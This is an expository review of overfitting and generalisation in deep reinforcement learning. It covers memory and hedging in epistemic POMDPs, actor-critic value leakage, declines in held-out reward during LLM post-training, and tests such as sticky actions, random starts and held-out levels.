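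A memoryless policy chooses its action from the current screen alone. If it is also deterministic, it picks the same door every time, so it either succeeds at once or never does. An agent that picks one of the three doors at random on each try fails ten times in a row with probability (2/3)¹⁰, or about 2%. An agent that remembers which doors it has tried needs at most three attempts.

| Behaviour on an unfamiliar colour | Success within 1 try | Within 2 tries | Within 10 tries |
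|---|---|---|---|
| Same door every time | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Random door each time | 33% | 56% | 98% |
| A new door each time | 33% | 67% | 100% |

An agent could have any of these habits on unfamiliar colours and still score perfectly in training, where it has learned the right door for every colour. If it gets only one try, the three habits are equally good. Image classification also allows only one try, since a classifier gives one answer per image and should give the most likely one. Hedging helps when the agent can act repeatedly and learn from the results.

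Ghosh and colleagues ran a similar experiment with pictures of clothing. The agent guessed a picture's label until it was right or had made 20 guesses, and lost 1 point for each wrong guess. They trained a deep Q-network (DQN), which predicts the return of each action and picks the action with the highest prediction, on 10,000 pictures. On new pictures, it either guessed correctly at once or repeated the same wrong label. It did worse than a version that guessed at random after its first mistake, and worse than an agent that worked through the labels from most to least likely. All three did equally well on the training pictures.

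#### The epistemic POMDP

The formal version of this argument uses a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which is an MDP in which the agent cannot see the whole state. Let D be everything the agent could learn from its training levels. Many complete environments M are consistent with D but differ in the levels it has not seen. In the door example, one M puts the exit for a purple background behind door 1, and another puts it behind door 2. At the start of each episode, the epistemic POMDP draws one M according to its probability given D. The agent does not know which one it is in. Its expected return is

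$$J_{\text{po}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M \mid D)}\big[J_M(\pi)\big]$$

Ghosh and colleagues prove that this equals the agent's expected return at test time, provided the probabilities assigned to environments before training were correct. The best policy for new levels is therefore the best policy for the POMDP, and that policy in general needs memory. The best policy without memory may need to randomise its actions, even though every M has a deterministic optimal policy.

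The right amount of randomness depends on what the agent believes. Suppose it believes the exit is behind door i with probability p_i, and it tries that door with probability π_i each time. With unlimited tries, the expected number of wrong ones is

$$\sum_i p_i\left(\frac{1}{\pi_i} - 1\right)$$

The average number of tries is smallest when π_i is proportional to the square root of p_i. If the agent's beliefs are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, it should try the doors with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The average is then 2.67 tries, compared with 3 if it chooses uniformly and 1.5 if it remembers the doors it has tried.

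An agent doesn't need to hedge if one policy is optimal in every environment it considers possible. But a policy that is optimal in almost all of them may still be a bad choice. In an example based on one of Ghosh and colleagues' proofs, an action earns 1 per step in 99% of the possible environments and loses 200 per step in the other 1%, while doing nothing earns 0. Always taking the action is optimal in 99% of the environments, but it averages 0.99 − 2 = −1.01 per step. Choosing at random between acting and doing nothing, with equal probability, loses only half as much on average.

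When an agent doesn't know which environment it is in, its best action can even be one that is optimal in none of the possible environments. Suppose two environments are equally likely. One action earns 1 in the first environment and loses 2 in the second, another action does the reverse, and doing nothing earns 0. A memoryless agent loses 0.5 per step on average with either action, so it should do nothing.

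Adding randomness everywhere does not solve the problem either. In another proof, the goal is at either the far left or the far right of a branching tree. A good memoryless agent picks a side at random and keeps going that way, so it succeeds on half its attempts. If the tree has ten levels of branches, an agent that chooses at random at every branch succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts.

#### How well does the argument hold up?

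Ghosh and colleagues tested the idea on four Procgen games with 200 training levels each. Their method, LEEP, trains four policies on overlapping samples of the levels and penalises each for departing from a combined policy. The combined policy keeps an action available if any of the four gives it a high probability. LEEP had higher test returns than PPO in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, and about the same in BigFish. With only 50 Maze levels, PPO's final policy did worse on new levels than the random policy it started from, while LEEP's did not.

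These results fit the argument but do not prove that hedging caused the improvement. The penalty also makes it harder for any one policy to specialise in its own levels, which could help by itself. A group of policies trained without the penalty did better than PPO but worse than LEEP, so combining several policies explains only part of the gain.

*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) supports the claim about memory with a proof about two environments that look the same at some point but require different actions there. If an agent performs nearly optimally in both and usually passes through that point, its memory must differ between the two. The result does not apply if some action is good enough in both environments.

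Information about the level can help an agent generalise or lead it to overfit, depending on how the agent uses it. Remembering that door 1 has just failed is useful in any level, while remembering that door 1 is the right one in the blue level is useful only there. Bertran and colleagues point out that an agent needs its past observations to work out what it cannot see, but can also use them to identify a training level. Consistent with this, Cobbe and colleagues suspected that the memory component of their maze agents contributed to poor generalisation.

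### Value estimates

PPO agents that learn from images usually have one network with two outputs. The policy output, or actor, chooses actions, and the value output, or critic, predicts the return. The actor and critic share most of their layers, so training the critic also changes the features the actor uses. *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu and Fergus, 2021) argues that this makes the actor overfit, because predicting the return accurately takes more information about the level than choosing a good action does.

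Two levels of Ninja, a Procgen platform game with a reward of 10 at the goal, begin with the same scene apart from the background and wall colours, and the right action in both is to move right. A PPO agent finished one in 24 steps and the other in 50. With a discount factor of 0.999, the values of the starting states are about 9.76 and 9.51. The agent cannot see how long a level is, so to predict these values it has to recognise the level, for instance by its background. The layers shared by the actor and critic then contain features that identify the level, and the actor may learn to depend on them.

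Several results support this account. In one Ninja level, a PPO agent trained on 200 levels predicted values that rose almost in a straight line as it approached the goal, as if they were calculated from the number of steps left. An agent trained on 10,000 levels did not show this pattern. Agents trained on more levels also predicted more similar values for the opening scenes of different levels.

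Raileanu and Fergus also found that agents with less accurate value predictions tended to do better on new levels in most games. This is weaker evidence, because the agents were trained on different numbers of levels, from 200 to 10,000. More levels make values harder to memorise and also improve generalisation, so value error and generalisation could rise together even if neither affects the other.

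Raileanu and Fergus ran a better test by changing the network itself. They gave the critic its own network and trained the actor's network to predict the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the policy's average. They compared this with a version whose actor network still predicted values. The version that predicted advantages did better on new levels in most games. Both versions had a separate critic, so the difference came from what the actor's network had to predict.

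The explanation fits some games better than others. In Maze, separating the networks and predicting advantages lowered the training score from 9.1 to 6.6 and left the test score at 5.5, so the gap shrank only because the agent did worse in training. In CaveFlyer, both scores fell. Raileanu and Fergus expect these changes to help most in games where the agent sees only part of the level and the levels differ in length.

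The evidence also does not settle whether the leaked information alters what the agent does. Changing the background of an image changed the internal features of ordinary PPO agents more than those of agents with separate networks, but the researchers found no clear difference in how much the action probabilities changed. Their measure of that change was imperfect, because several Procgen actions have the same effect.

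#### Measuring the leak directly

Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, compared PPO agents on Procgen whose actor and critic shared a network with agents that used separate networks. They measured how much information the networks' features contained about which training level the agent was in. With separate networks, the actor's features contained 20% less of this information than the shared features, and the critic's contained 35% more. This would be expected if the critic needs to recognise levels and the actor does not. Separate networks also scored higher, even against a shared network four times as large, so their extra parameters do not explain the improvement.

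Other results in the same study suggest that value information is not harmful in itself. After separation, the actor's features contained 37% more information about values than the shared features, even though the actor no longer had to predict them. Garcin and colleagues attribute this to the data the agent collected, because the critic's estimates influence which actions the actor learns, and so which situations the agent meets. These situations happened to contain more information about value.

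Garcin and colleagues also studied phasic policy gradient, a variant of PPO that periodically trains the actor's features to predict values. It improved scores when it used large and varied batches of experience. They conclude that the actor benefits from value information that holds across levels, such as that being near the goal is good, and is harmed by information specific to one level. Adding advantage prediction to the actor made no noticeable difference in their experiments, which casts doubt on that part of Raileanu and Fergus's explanation. Raileanu and Fergus acknowledge that they have no firm theoretical argument for why predicting advantages helps.

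The textbook-style overview *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also says that sharing layers between the actor and critic saves computation and can help the network learn useful features, but that the two may need different features.

#### Learning values from other predictions

Value learning may also encourage memorisation even without shared layers, because each TD target depends on the network's own next prediction. Bengio, Pineau and Precup (2020), in *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning*, studied how much an update for one state changes the predictions for others. If it changes them very little, the network behaves like a lookup table, storing a separate prediction for each state.

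An experiment on Atari games compared DQN-style learning with training a network to copy the values of an already trained agent. When the network was copying these fixed values, an update improved its predictions for neighbouring moments of play more than ten times as much as in DQN-style learning. Because the games and the kind of network were the same, DQN's tendency to learn each moment separately, like a lookup table, seems to come from its targets, which change as the network learns. Updates for neighbouring moments also became more alike when the targets relied more on rewards received and less on the network's own predictions.

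They tested the link to generalisation on a picture-uncovering task like the one Zhang, Ballas and Pineau used. Among agents that learned values, less sharing between states tended to go with a larger generalisation gap, given enough training pictures. The number of training pictures affected the gap much more. Agents trained by a pure policy-gradient method, with no value function, showed no clear link between sharing and the gap.

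## Does test reward fall with longer training, or only stop rising?

Early stopping improves the final agent only if return on held-out levels falls as training continues. Even a policy that relies on features of its training levels does not necessarily keep getting worse on new ones. Researchers have found that held-out return can fall, level off or keep rising, and some of the falls have causes other than memorisation.

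### Maze and game agents

The over-training that Zhang and colleagues saw in their mazes affected a few agents with small training sets. For many others, especially those with larger training sets, test return stayed stable for up to about a billion steps. With at most 200 steps per episode, an agent with ten levels plays each one at least half a million times in a billion steps. The researchers plotted the five agents with the highest training return in each setting, so they had no reason to leave out agents whose test return had dropped.

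Cobbe and colleagues published test curves for every Procgen training set they used, but they do not discuss whether any curve falls. They describe their 200 million training steps as an arbitrary number taken from the Atari benchmark, and they did not tune it. A fixed length makes algorithms easy to compare, but we cannot tell from the final score whether an agent did better earlier in training.

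Test reward fell for at least one Procgen agent. Ghosh and colleagues trained a PPO agent on 50 Maze levels, and by the end of training it did worse on new levels than its random starting policy had.

### Can early training do lasting damage?

Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020), in *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, propose one way training might harm generalisation over time. A reinforcement learning agent's training data keep changing. As the policy improves, the agent reaches new states, the correct values of old states change, and so do the TD targets. Igl and colleagues suspected that training on such shifting data might leave a network with poor features even after the data settle.

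The researchers tested this on image classification, where they could control the data. They trained networks for 2,500 passes through a collection of small photographs and altered the training data during the first 1,000. One network started with a small fraction of the photographs and received more after each pass. Another started with wrong labels that were gradually corrected, and a third had wrong labels that changed at every pass and became rarer. For the last 1,500 passes, every network trained on the full set with correct labels. These networks reached almost the same final training accuracy as one that had the full, correct data from the start, but their test accuracy was considerably lower and did not recover.

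Their explanation is that a network tends to reuse features it has already learned if they work reasonably well, even when better ones are available. In a follow-up experiment, they varied how much of the early data was correct, then measured how useful the early features were for the real task. Features that supported only about 30% accuracy did little harm to the final network, while features that supported around 60% markedly lowered its test accuracy. This fits the explanation, because training would tend to replace useless features but might keep mediocre ones. It also counts against the idea that bad data make the network unable to learn, since the worst early data should then have done the most harm.

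The evidence from reinforcement learning is less direct. Igl and colleagues periodically trained a fresh network to copy the current agent, then continued training with the copy. On six Procgen games with 500 training levels each, this raised the average test return. In Climber, test return improved but training return did not, which would be expected if the old network behaved well on its training levels but had poor features. However, Igl and colleagues mention earlier work in which copying a network into a fresh one of the same design improved test accuracy even when the data had never changed, so the copying may also have helped for reasons unrelated to changing data.

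This theory explains a permanently lower plateau in test reward better than a late decline. In the image experiment, the damaged networks levelled off at a lower test accuracy. An agent whose data keep changing might accumulate damage and get worse, but the experiments did not test that. Early stopping would also do little to fix the damage seen in the experiments, because a network stopped early would keep the features it learned from the early data.

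### Falling scores in code repair

More recent evidence of decline comes from *BuggyMLE*, in which Wu, Qiang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B, a language model with nine billion parameters, to repair machine-learning code. They took working repositories, each a set of files for training and evaluating a model, and had an AI agent insert bugs that made the results worse. Qwen3.5-9B then had to find and fix the bugs by reading files, editing them and running commands.

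The model first learned by imitating successful repairs, mostly by stronger models. It then trained with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several attempts at the same task and makes the actions in better-than-average attempts more probable. If G attempts earn rewards R₁ to R_G, the advantage of attempt i is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

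The group's average replaces a learned value function. Here, G was 8 and each training step used ten tasks, making 80 repair attempts per step.

The researchers compared three curricula, each with 40 training repositories. They measured difficulty by the number of separate blocks of code that the inserted bugs changed. The bugs changed 1 to 5 blocks in Easy Only and 30 to 34 in Hard Only. All Difficulties began with 1 to 5 blocks, moved to 10 to 12, and finished with 30 to 34, using the same repositories with new bugs at each stage. In most stages, half the reward depended on how much of the lost performance the model recovered, and half on the share of bugs that another language model judged it had fixed.

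During training, they also measured the model's score on 37 held-out tasks, and in all three runs this score eventually declined. For each run, they chose the checkpoint with the highest held-out score at the curriculum's target difficulty, then tested it on 22 other repositories. The third column below is based on the assumption that training used the 40 repositories equally often, and the last three columns give the percentage of test repositories fully repaired.

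| Curriculum | Chosen checkpoint | Attempts per repository by then | Held-out score afterwards | 1 bug | 5 bugs | 10 bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy Only | Step 150 | 300 | Declined over 50 more steps | 50.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| All Difficulties | Step 72 of the last stage, 316 in total | 632 | Declined | 72.7 | 22.7 | 18.2 |
| Hard Only | Step 400 | 800 | Dropped sharply | 22.7 | 18.2 | 9.1 |

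In the last stage of All Difficulties, the held-out score rose from 0.44 to 0.63 by the chosen checkpoint. Twenty steps into that stage, the researchers cut the number of turns allowed per attempt from 80 to 60. The share of attempts that ran out of turns rose from 42% to 81%, and training reward fell for a while before the model learned to finish sooner. A brief fall in reward can therefore come from a change in the training set-up.

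Wu, Qiang and colleagues call the late declines overfitting. This is plausible, since the model had attempted each repository hundreds of times. But they used 40 repositories in every run, so the experiment cannot show whether more repositories would have delayed the decline. Chance alone would also be expected to cause some decline after the best checkpoint, because the highest point on a noisy curve is partly luck, but it is less likely to explain the sharp drop in Hard Only. They ran only the chosen checkpoints on the final test, so the results do not show how many fewer repairs the later ones would have made.

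The selection rule also protected the model only at the difficulty used for selection. On test repositories with one bug, the chosen Hard Only model ran out of time in 12 of 22 attempts. The Easy Only model stopped too soon in 17 of 22 attempts with five bugs and in 17 of 22 with ten. Every test repository was new to both models, so unfamiliar repositories alone cannot explain these failures. The models had learned habits that suited one difficulty but not another.

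### Declines that have other causes

Held-out performance can also fall because training breaks down. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) trained a smaller language model on the same 160 software tasks for a long time to stress-test the training method. Two standard training recipes reached about 70% reward and then became unstable. The instability was especially severe with asynchronous training, where the model generating the attempts can lag behind the one being updated. Memorisation cannot explain a fall in reward on the training tasks, because a model that has memorised them should keep scoring well.

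In *EvoLM* (2025), performance dropped sharply in the runs with 350,000 and 400,000 reinforcement learning examples. The models had learned to write much longer answers, which often exceeded the length limit. The drop came with more training examples, so a shortage of examples did not cause it.

A flawed reward can also make test performance fall. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026), a model answered each problem several times and earned reward for answers that matched its most common one. At first this worked about as well as training with the correct answers, and sometimes better on three benchmarks. With further training, the model's answers matched each other more often, but the most common answer was correct less often, and validation performance fell.

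Training performance helps to separate these cases. A model that has memorised its training tasks still does well on them, whereas a breakdown in training lowers reward on those tasks too. If the reward is flawed, it keeps rising in training while the share of training problems answered correctly falls. Choosing an earlier checkpoint can help in all these cases, but adding training environments directly addresses only memorisation.

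### When accuracy levels off

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that validation accuracy levelled off with longer training. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the model's answers. The model made 20 passes through a set of mathematics problems, with eight attempts at each problem per pass. Accuracy rose on both the training and validation problems over the first five passes. After that, training accuracy rose from 68.7% to 77.1%, while validation accuracy stayed at around 72%.

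*On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) reports a similar mismatch. Standard GRPO earned much more training reward than a variant that periodically kept only the largest component of the changes in the model's weights, but it did not do correspondingly better on test problems.

Chen and colleagues also measured pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

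$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

On two other collections of problems, both held out from training, pass@1 rose slightly between the fifth and twentieth training passes, from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

Training can lower pass@256 (the chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts) without lowering average pass@1 (the success rate on a single attempt), because it reinforces the solutions the model already finds often and makes rarer ones less likely. Suppose the model solves a difficult problem in 2% of attempts, which gives it a pass@256 of 99%. If further training lowers its success rate to 0.1%, pass@1 on that problem falls by only 1.9 percentage points, but pass@256 falls from 99% to 23%. A small improvement on easier problems can offset this loss in the average pass@1.

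Chen and colleagues tested this explanation by updating the model only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts. This raised pass@256 on difficult benchmarks above the original model's. So the decline depends on which problems the updates use, and longer training does not have to cause it. Chen and colleagues call any updates that no longer improve the chosen measure "overtraining", including those on the flat part of the curve. Stopping after five passes would have mattered to someone who plans to sample many answers and check them, even though the usual accuracy curve had only levelled off.

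### Training on a single problem

The strongest evidence against stopping when training accuracy levels off comes from *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, by Wang, Yang and colleagues. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO on a single algebra problem, which asks for the wind speed that produces a given pressure on a sail. The model could already do most of the steps but didn't consistently get the last one, a cube root, right.

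| Training problems | Accuracy on MATH500 | Average over six mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0% | 17.6% |
| 1 | 73.6% | 35.7% |
| 1,209 | 73.6% | 35.9% |

Accuracy on the training problem approached 100% before step 100, but average test accuracy rose another 3.4 percentage points between steps 100 and 1,540. With a different training problem, about geometry, it rose 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. Someone who stopped training once the model reliably solved its one problem would have missed these gains.

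The same study also trained the same starting model on a larger set of 1,209 problems. After 2,000 steps, training accuracy was still rising, but test accuracy had not improved significantly since step 1,000 and, unlike in the run with fewer problems, had begun to drop.

Wang and colleagues checked whether the late improvement was a case of grokking, in which a network first memorises its training data and begins to generalise only much later. Grokking usually depends strongly on weight decay, a penalty that keeps the network's parameters small, but weight decay made almost no difference in their experiments. An entropy bonus, which rewards the model for varied output, had a larger effect. Test accuracy improved little after about step 150 without the bonus. Adding it raised average accuracy by 2.3 points, and sampling more varied attempts during training added another 0.8.

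In GRPO, when all eight attempts at a problem are correct, they earn the same reward and every advantage is zero. The reward then stops changing the model, but the entropy bonus still encourages it to try different ways of writing a solution. This may be why the model could train for so long without harm.

#### Objections and replications

Part of the improvement has little to do with learning from the problem. With the entropy bonus alone and no reward for correct answers, accuracy on MATH500 still rose to 63.4%. When the researchers replaced the correct answer with an absurd number that the model never produced, it rose to 64.4%. They found that much of the gain for some training problems came from the model learning to format its answers as expected, and that the same was true of training on the larger set.

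The late gains may also be somewhat exaggerated, because Wang and colleagues chose their best checkpoints using the test benchmarks. This matters more for the 3.4-point rise than for the 9.9-point one.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, repeated one-example training with other models and tasks. They found that the training worked only when the model was already good at the kind of task being tested. The table shows accuracy in percent. In the operation puzzles, the model must apply newly defined mathematical operations. SynLogic contains 35 kinds of logic puzzle.

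| Model and test | No training | One selected example | Full training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 40.8 | 65.2 | 71.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, operation puzzles | 27.2 | 69.2 | 82.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SynLogic | 1.5 | 0.8 | 42.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH500 | 32.5 | 30.3 | 38.6 |

Randomly chosen examples worked nearly as well for Qwen on MATH500, reaching 58.7% and 63.0% accuracy. Training on a single logic puzzle lowered Qwen's accuracy on BBH, a broad set of reasoning tasks, from 45.2% to 39.9%, while the full training set raised it to 62.7%.

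The test problems may have been in Qwen's earlier training data, which could explain the results in mathematics. Given the first 80% of a MATH500 problem, Qwen completed the rest word for word in 40% of cases. However, Wu, Wang and colleagues found no sign that the operation puzzles were in that data, and Qwen improved on those too.

Their experiments confirm that training on one example can help. They trained for only 300 steps, so they did not confirm that accuracy keeps rising long after the model has mastered that example. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on one mathematics problem also improved results in subjects far from mathematics.

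### What separates these cases?

The table compares the runs by how often they repeated each training environment. The numbers of attempts are estimates based on each study's batch sizes and training lengths.

| Run | Training environments | Attempts at each one | Starting point | Held-out performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes, small set | 10 | At least 500,000 by the end | Random parameters | Fell for a few agents with small sets |
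| Mazes, large set | 10,000 | At least 500 by the end | Random parameters | Mostly stable |
| BuggyMLE, Easy Only | 40 | 300 at the peak | Pretrained, then taught by example | Fell |
| BuggyMLE, Hard Only | 40 | 800 at the peak | Pretrained, then taught by example | Fell sharply |
| Mathematics, 20 passes | 7,500 | 40 when it levelled off | Pretrained on mathematics | Level for pass@1 |
| Mathematics, larger set | 1,209 | 850 when it levelled off | Pretrained on mathematics | Levelled off, then began to drop |
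| Mathematics, one problem | 1 | 1.6 million at step 1,540 | Pretrained on mathematics | Still rising |

Repetition alone does not predict whether test reward will fall or only stop rising. Zhang and colleagues partly tested the effect of the number of training environments by varying it within one maze task, and found over-training only with small sets. The overfitting at 100 repetitions in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* is consistent with this, but that study compared final models, so it does not show whether the model had been better earlier in its own run.

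The one-problem result seems to contradict this pattern, perhaps because the rewards differ. A mathematics answer is either right or wrong, so once the model always solves its problem, GRPO has nothing left to reinforce. But a code repair can get partial credit, and two attempts at the same repository will rarely get exactly the same reward, so training keeps adjusting the model to the same 40 repositories. One could test this conjecture by training on BuggyMLE with a reward only for complete repairs.

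Pretraining is another likely factor. Wu, Wang and colleagues have good evidence that a model's existing ability determines whether one example helps at all, but they did not test whether that ability also prevents a later decline. Pretraining alone cannot prevent one, since the BuggyMLE model was pretrained and had also practised repairs before reinforcement learning, and its held-out score still fell.

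Differences in training length are the hardest to interpret. One step in the maze study is a single move, while one step in BuggyMLE is 80 attempts to repair a repository, each of which can take dozens of turns. The peaks at steps 150 and 400 therefore don't show when another run should stop, even if it also uses GRPO.

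## Which tests reveal overfitting, and which miss it?

The standard Atari games have no generator for new levels, so researchers could not measure return on held-out levels as they can in mazes. Instead, they added randomness to the games, hoping that agents that had memorised them would fail. This exposes an agent that replays a fixed sequence of actions, but an overfitted neural network can still get a nearly perfect score.

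### Adding randomness to the game

In the original Atari simulator, a game always starts in the same state, and the same actions always lead to the same result. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) explains how Brute, the algorithm that replays a fixed sequence of button presses, exploits this. Brute stores the sequences it has tried as a tree, with the rewards along each branch. One try shows exactly what a sequence earns, so Brute replays the best branch so far and occasionally presses a random button to look for a better one.

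To counter this, Machado and colleagues introduced sticky actions. If the agent chooses action a_t at step t, the simulator executes

$$A_t = \begin{cases} a_t & \text{with probability } 1-\zeta \\ a_{t-1} & \text{with probability } \zeta \end{cases}$$

They set ζ, the probability that the previous action repeats, to 0.25. If a memorised sequence changes buttons 20 times, the chance that every change happens on time is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%.

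They ran Brute and two learning methods for 50 million frames, with and without sticky actions. The learning methods were DQN and Sarsa(λ), an older method that used hand-designed features of the screen. The table gives average scores without sticky actions before the slash and with them after it.

| Game | Brute | Sarsa(λ) | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 / 308 | 4,173 / 3,411 | 3,501 / 3,123 |
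| Beam Rider | 1,132 / 428 | 2,098 / 1,851 | 4,687 / 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 / 0.0 | 32.1 / 31.8 | 32.2 / 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 / 81 | 1,340 / 1,204 | 1,397 / 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 / 148 | 723 / 583 | 673 / 687 |

Brute had the highest score in Asterix and Space Invaders without sticky actions. With sticky actions, it had the lowest score in every game, while the learning methods lost at most about a fifth of their score.

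Another common test varies where the episode begins. In Atari, researchers let the game run for a random time before the agent takes over, or start the agent from a point in a recorded human game. Zhang and colleagues describe both random starts and sticky actions as effective against Brute, but Machado and colleagues demonstrated this only for sticky actions. They say methods like Brute still perform well with random starts, because the game is deterministic after that. Brute can presumably learn a separate sequence for each start.

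Random starts expose an agent that has memorised a game from a single starting point. Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games*, took a neural network that had evolved on fully deterministic games and delayed its start by up to 499 frames, which changed its score in 60 of 61 games. But the delay also badly hurt a second, more robust network that had evolved with some random actions. Hausknecht and Stone preferred to test by repeating actions at random, because this hurt the memorising network and barely affected the robust one.

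### Why an overfitted network can pass

Zhang and colleagues trained maze agents without sticky actions or random starting squares, then tested them in the same mazes with one or both added. In Basic mazes, agents trained on only ten levels still scored highly in all these tests, although they did badly in new mazes.

The researchers also varied the stickiness from 0 to nearly 1. The curves for agents trained on 10 levels and on 10,000 levels were almost identical, although their returns on new mazes differed widely. The result was the same whether the environment repeated the action the agent had last chosen or the action last executed. When it repeated the last executed action with a stickiness of 0.99, every agent failed because the environment kept repeating the initial "stay" action.

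One agent trained on ten Tunnel levels shows how a network can memorise a level and still cope with sticky actions. In one training maze, the agent tried to move right, but the environment repeated the agent's previous action and moved it up, so it stepped back down and tried again. It collected both valuable objects in about 45 steps, compared with about 30 without sticky actions, and lost only a few hundredths of a point for failed moves.

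Brute would have failed here because it follows a fixed sequence of actions, whereas the network chooses each action from its current observation. Zhang and colleagues describe such a network as having memorised a "soft" lookup table. Because the network samples its actions during training, it has often ended up a square or two off its usual route and learned what to do there. A sticky action usually moves it to one of these squares.

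A more distant starting point can put the agent in unfamiliar states. When the same agent started the same maze from a different square, it stayed in the bottom right corner for all 200 steps. But an agent trained on 1,000 levels with random rewards passed even this test, because it could reach the objects it had memorised from anywhere in the maze.

Both tests change the agent's route through a level but not the level itself. If an agent has memorised that a maze's exit is to the left, that is still true when it starts elsewhere or slips a step off course. Cobbe and colleagues make a similar criticism of sticky actions in Atari in their Procgen paper, arguing that they are only a superficial remedy because agents still encounter nearly identical states.

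Sticky actions also make scores harder to interpret. One well-trained maze agent lost a point when a sticky action moved it onto a harmful object. Such accidents should affect all agents about equally, so they may not distort comparisons much, but a lower score under sticky actions is not by itself evidence of memorisation.

### Testing on new levels

The direct test is to let the agent play levels it has never trained on. Zhang and colleagues do this during training with a test worker that runs alongside four training workers. The test worker never calculates or sends back updates to the network, so the network cannot learn from the test levels.

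Test levels can influence a network in other ways, which also need checking. For example, batch normalisation rescales the signals inside a network using their average and spread. In the CoinRun experiments, Cobbe and colleagues tested agents using running averages of these statistics from training, and allowed no further learning. By contrast, an earlier benchmark based on *Sonic the Hedgehog* allowed a million steps of practice on the test levels, so it measured how quickly an agent adapts as well as how well it generalises.

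Testing on new levels reveals memorisation that the other tests miss. The agents trained with random rewards could move around a new maze, but they had no way to predict which objects were valuable there.

### What new levels from the same generator can miss

Testing on held-out levels doesn't reveal whether an agent relies on a regularity that the generator gives every level. In CoinRun, the coin is always at the far right, so an agent that ignored the coin and ran right could do just as well on new levels as on training levels. Detecting a shortcut like this requires changing the game, for example by moving the coin.

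Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, changed Atari games by altering their memory while they ran. In Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball, and earlier work had found that agents use the paddle's position to judge where the ball is. Blüml and colleagues made the opponent stand still after returning the ball. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, they stopped all the cars.

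The agents had trained for 200 million frames with 25% sticky actions, so they could not have relied on one exact sequence of actions. Even so, IMPALA, the strongest type of agent, lost more than half its performance in 10 of 15 changed games, and the other deep agents did worse. Blüml and colleagues subtracted the score of a random player, measured separately in the original and changed games. This matters because a simpler game can also be easier for a random player.

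About 130 people played the same games, and they did better on the changed version in 13 of the 15. Practice may explain part of that improvement, since people always played the changed version last and, unlike the agents, were still learning. But even without practice, a player who understood Freeway would be unlikely to do worse when the cars stand still. The agents' drops in performance are therefore good evidence that they relied on shortcuts. They are not a generalisation gap in the usual sense, because the changed games do not come from the distribution the agents trained on.

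### Comparing an agent with random play

An agent's score on new levels can be hard to interpret without a reference point. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* uses the return from random play, called the random floor, and measures it separately on the training and held-out levels.

The study trained PPO agents on 200 levels of each of eight Procgen games for 8 million steps and tested them on 100 held-out levels. The table gives averages over six runs per game. In the first two columns of returns, the agents sampled actions from the policy's probabilities, as in training. The last column shows returns for the same agents when they always took the most probable action.

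| Game | Training return | Held-out return | Gap | Random floor, held-out | Held-out return, most probable action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 18.12 | 18.35 | −0.23 | 1.67 | 17.89 |
| FruitBot | 24.10 | 22.89 | 1.22 | −2.66 | 25.79 |
| BigFish | 4.40 | 2.82 | 1.58 | 0.84 | 3.19 |
| CoinRun | 5.74 | 5.72 | 0.02 | 3.28 | 3.57 |
| Miner | 7.48 | 5.93 | 1.55 | 1.17 | 0.60 |
| Dodgeball | 1.69 | 1.09 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.82 |
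| BossFight | 1.70 | 1.36 | 0.34 | 0.09 | 2.28 |
| Heist | 4.42 | 2.88 | 1.54 | 3.15 | 0.45 |

Miner and Heist have almost the same generalisation gap, but the agents performed very differently on new levels. In Miner, they scored five times as much as random play, so most of what they learned carried over. In Heist, they did no better than random play. Each Heist level gives a reward of either 10 or nothing, so the agents completed about 29% of the new levels and the random player about 32%.

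A small gap can also mean that an agent has learned very little. In BossFight, where the maximum return is about 13, the study compared two kinds of network:

| Network | Training return | Held-out return | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard IMPALA network | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| Variant that combines image features at several scales | 2.98 | 2.35 | 0.62 |

Choosing the network with the smaller gap would mean accepting less than a sixth of the other network's held-out return. Cobbe and colleagues likewise found that some Procgen games had small gaps only because agents did badly on both sets of levels.

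Measuring the floor on both sets also shows whether one set is easier. If R is the agent's return and F is the floor, the gap in performance above chance is

$$(R_{\text{train}} - F_{\text{train}}) - (R_{\text{held-out}} - F_{\text{held-out}})$$

In Heist, the random player scored 3.54 on the training levels and 3.15 on the held-out levels, a gap of 0.39 even though it had learned nothing. That gap is small enough to be chance. Subtracting it reduces the agents' gap from 1.54 to 1.15.

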